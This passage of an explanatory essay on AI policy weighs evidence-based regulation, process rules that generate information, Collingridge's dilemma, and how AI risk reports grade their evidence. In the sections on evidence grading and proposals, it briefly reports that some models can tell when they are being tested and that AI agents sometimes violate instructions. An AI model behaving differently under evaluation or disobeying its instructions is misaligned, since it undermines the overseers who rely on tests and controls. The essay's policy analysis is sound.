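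Casper and colleagues see a similar conflict of interest in AI. They report that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry ties that it did not disclose, including a senior post at Meta and ties to several start-ups. A note about some authors' unlisted affiliations was later added to the article.

This history is a good reason to check who is asking for more proof, but it does not show that they are wrong. Companies facing regulation would probably ask for more evidence whether or not their products were dangerous, so the request is almost no evidence either way. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect, because people who demanded more proof about smoking in 1965 were ignoring plenty of it, whereas those who ask for more proof about AI are right that nobody has observed an AI catastrophe.

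### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* distinguishes between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing information.

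They list 15 goals for governments, such as requiring developers to register their most advanced systems, let outsiders assess the risks, report serious incidents, and document how they would shut a system down. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and partly adopted five, while Britain had adopted only one, a government institute for studying AI.

The threshold formula counts only the risk that a measure removes directly, so it leaves out the value of such rules. Suppose a government puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.5 per cent and is considering the measure that costs 1 unit and is justified only if that probability is at least 1 per cent. It should not adopt the measure yet. Now suppose a reporting rule that costs 0.05 units has a 10 per cent chance of showing that the true risk is 4 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance of showing that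 it is about 0.11 per cent. Weighted by their chances, these two figures average 0.5 per cent, which matches the government's original estimate.

If the news is bad, the government adopts the measure, which saves 0.04 × 100 = 4 units at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 3. Otherwise it does nothing. The reporting rule is therefore worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 units, six times its cost, although it prevents no accidents itself. This assumes the information arrives in time. If the chance of that were only one in ten, the rule would be worth 0.03 units, less than its cost of 0.05.

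Casper and colleagues consider two objections to their 15 goals. The first is that the paperwork would burden developers. They answer that large companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts, and that wrongly making a few firms register would do negligible harm. This answer is too optimistic about smaller developers, who may not have lawyers or safety staff. The second is that reporting rules could lead to stricter ones. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

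The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and the other advocates of evidence-led policy acknowledge that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies exploited scientific uncertainty. They also want testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring of harms, and legal protection for independent researchers. Both sides want stronger evidence for rules that would be costly or hard to reverse. Bommasani and Casper are both in the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

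Casper and colleagues differ in emphasis from the 2024 article, which they say was too vague to act on and gave regulators no specific role in gathering evidence. They want governments to start by imposing legal duties to produce information. Casado's position of waiting until researchers understand the marginal risk is further from theirs, because it obliges nobody to help measure that risk.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

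In 1980 David Collingridge described why governments find it hard to control new technologies. Early on, they can easily change a technology but cannot foresee its harms. When cars were new, for example, a British royal commission thought the worst problem was the dust they raised from unsurfaced roads. By the time the harms are obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised people to choose technologies and policies that they could correct cheaply if the choice turned out to be mistaken, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

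Bengio and colleagues describe a version of the same problem, which they call the "evidence dilemma", with more attention to mistakes by governments. AI capabilities change from month to month, but major laws usually take years. Developers keep much of what they know private, and tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, describes the dilemma in nearly the same terms. Policymakers need evidence to make important decisions, but by the time they have it, the decisions may come too late. The panel calls this "serious but not insurmountable" and suggests harder tests, research into how models work internally, and monitoring after release. Bengio co-chairs the 40-member panel, so its agreement with the earlier report is not fully independent.

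Collingridge's advice is useful for AI because some choices are much easier to undo than others. A government can repeal a reporting rule, but a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall them, and other people can remove the model's safeguards. But his approach assumes that people can still correct a mistake after they notice it. Pessimists fear a failure that nobody could correct, and preventing one would mean acting before the evidence was clear.

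### How the two reports grade their evidence

A government that wants to compare a risk with a threshold needs to know how probable scientists think the risk is and how good their evidence is. IPCC authors report these separately, using fixed terms. The two AI reports mostly describe the evidence in ordinary language.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish risks with "robust empirical evidence", such as harms from AI-generated media, from future risks that researchers study through modelling, laboratory experiments and theory. They list gaps in the evidence and put an asterisk beside references from AI companies or written mainly by their staff. The asterisk is a useful marker of possible bias, and the IPCC's confidence scale has no equivalent. They say that expert opinion on loss of control varies greatly and that there is not enough evidence to tell how the behaviour of present systems will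 carry over to future ones.

Under the IPCC's rules, that description would probably be rated as having limited evidence and low agreement, with no confidence level. The finding that models can sometimes recognise a test would rate much higher, because both outside evaluators and developers have observed it. The AI report doesn't include these ratings, though a reader can work them out.

The UN panel says that its report represents a broad consensus and that no member has to endorse every point. It gives seven examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, the environment and the misuse of biology. Loss of control is not among them, but the panel warns elsewhere in the report that the gap between AI's abilities and people's methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Here "may" could mean a probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 3.

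In the United Nations press release (2026), Bengio says that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is true, but scientists could say the same whether the risk was one in a billion or one in two, so a government cannot use the statement to judge whether the risk exceeds any threshold. The panel could make its first full report, planned for 2027, more useful by grading each step towards a catastrophe separately, even if several of the grades were low.

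### What particular proposals need

The UN panel's mandate bars it from prescribing policy, but its July report identifies several needs that governments could turn into rules. One is for independent, standardised assessment of advanced AI, as already happens with medicines and aircraft. The case for this requires evidence that companies' own tests are inadequate, but not a high probability of extinction. There is a good deal of such evidence, since developers design most of the tests themselves and some models can tell when they are being tested. A rule that also let the assessors block a release would be substantive, and would need stronger evidence that their judgements were reliable.

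The panel also wants human oversight of AI agents to be measurable, with clear expectations about when a person should step in and whether the agent's actions can be undone. There is evidence that agents sometimes violate instructions, but the evidence that human oversight would solve this problem is weaker. The panel warns that adding a human reviewer to every step does not automatically improve results, so governments should test different kinds of oversight before making one compulsory everywhere.

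A pause needs much more evidence. In March 2023, many AI scientists signed a letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Suppose such a pause cost 20 units and removed a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000. The pause would be worth taking only if the probability of catastrophe were above 20 ÷ 100, or 20 per cent, which is far above the median estimate of either group in the tournament. If the pause only postponed the same catastrophe by six months, it would remove almost none of the risk, and almost no probability would be high enough to justify it. Its supporters therefore have to show what people would learn or build during those six months that would make the next systems safer.
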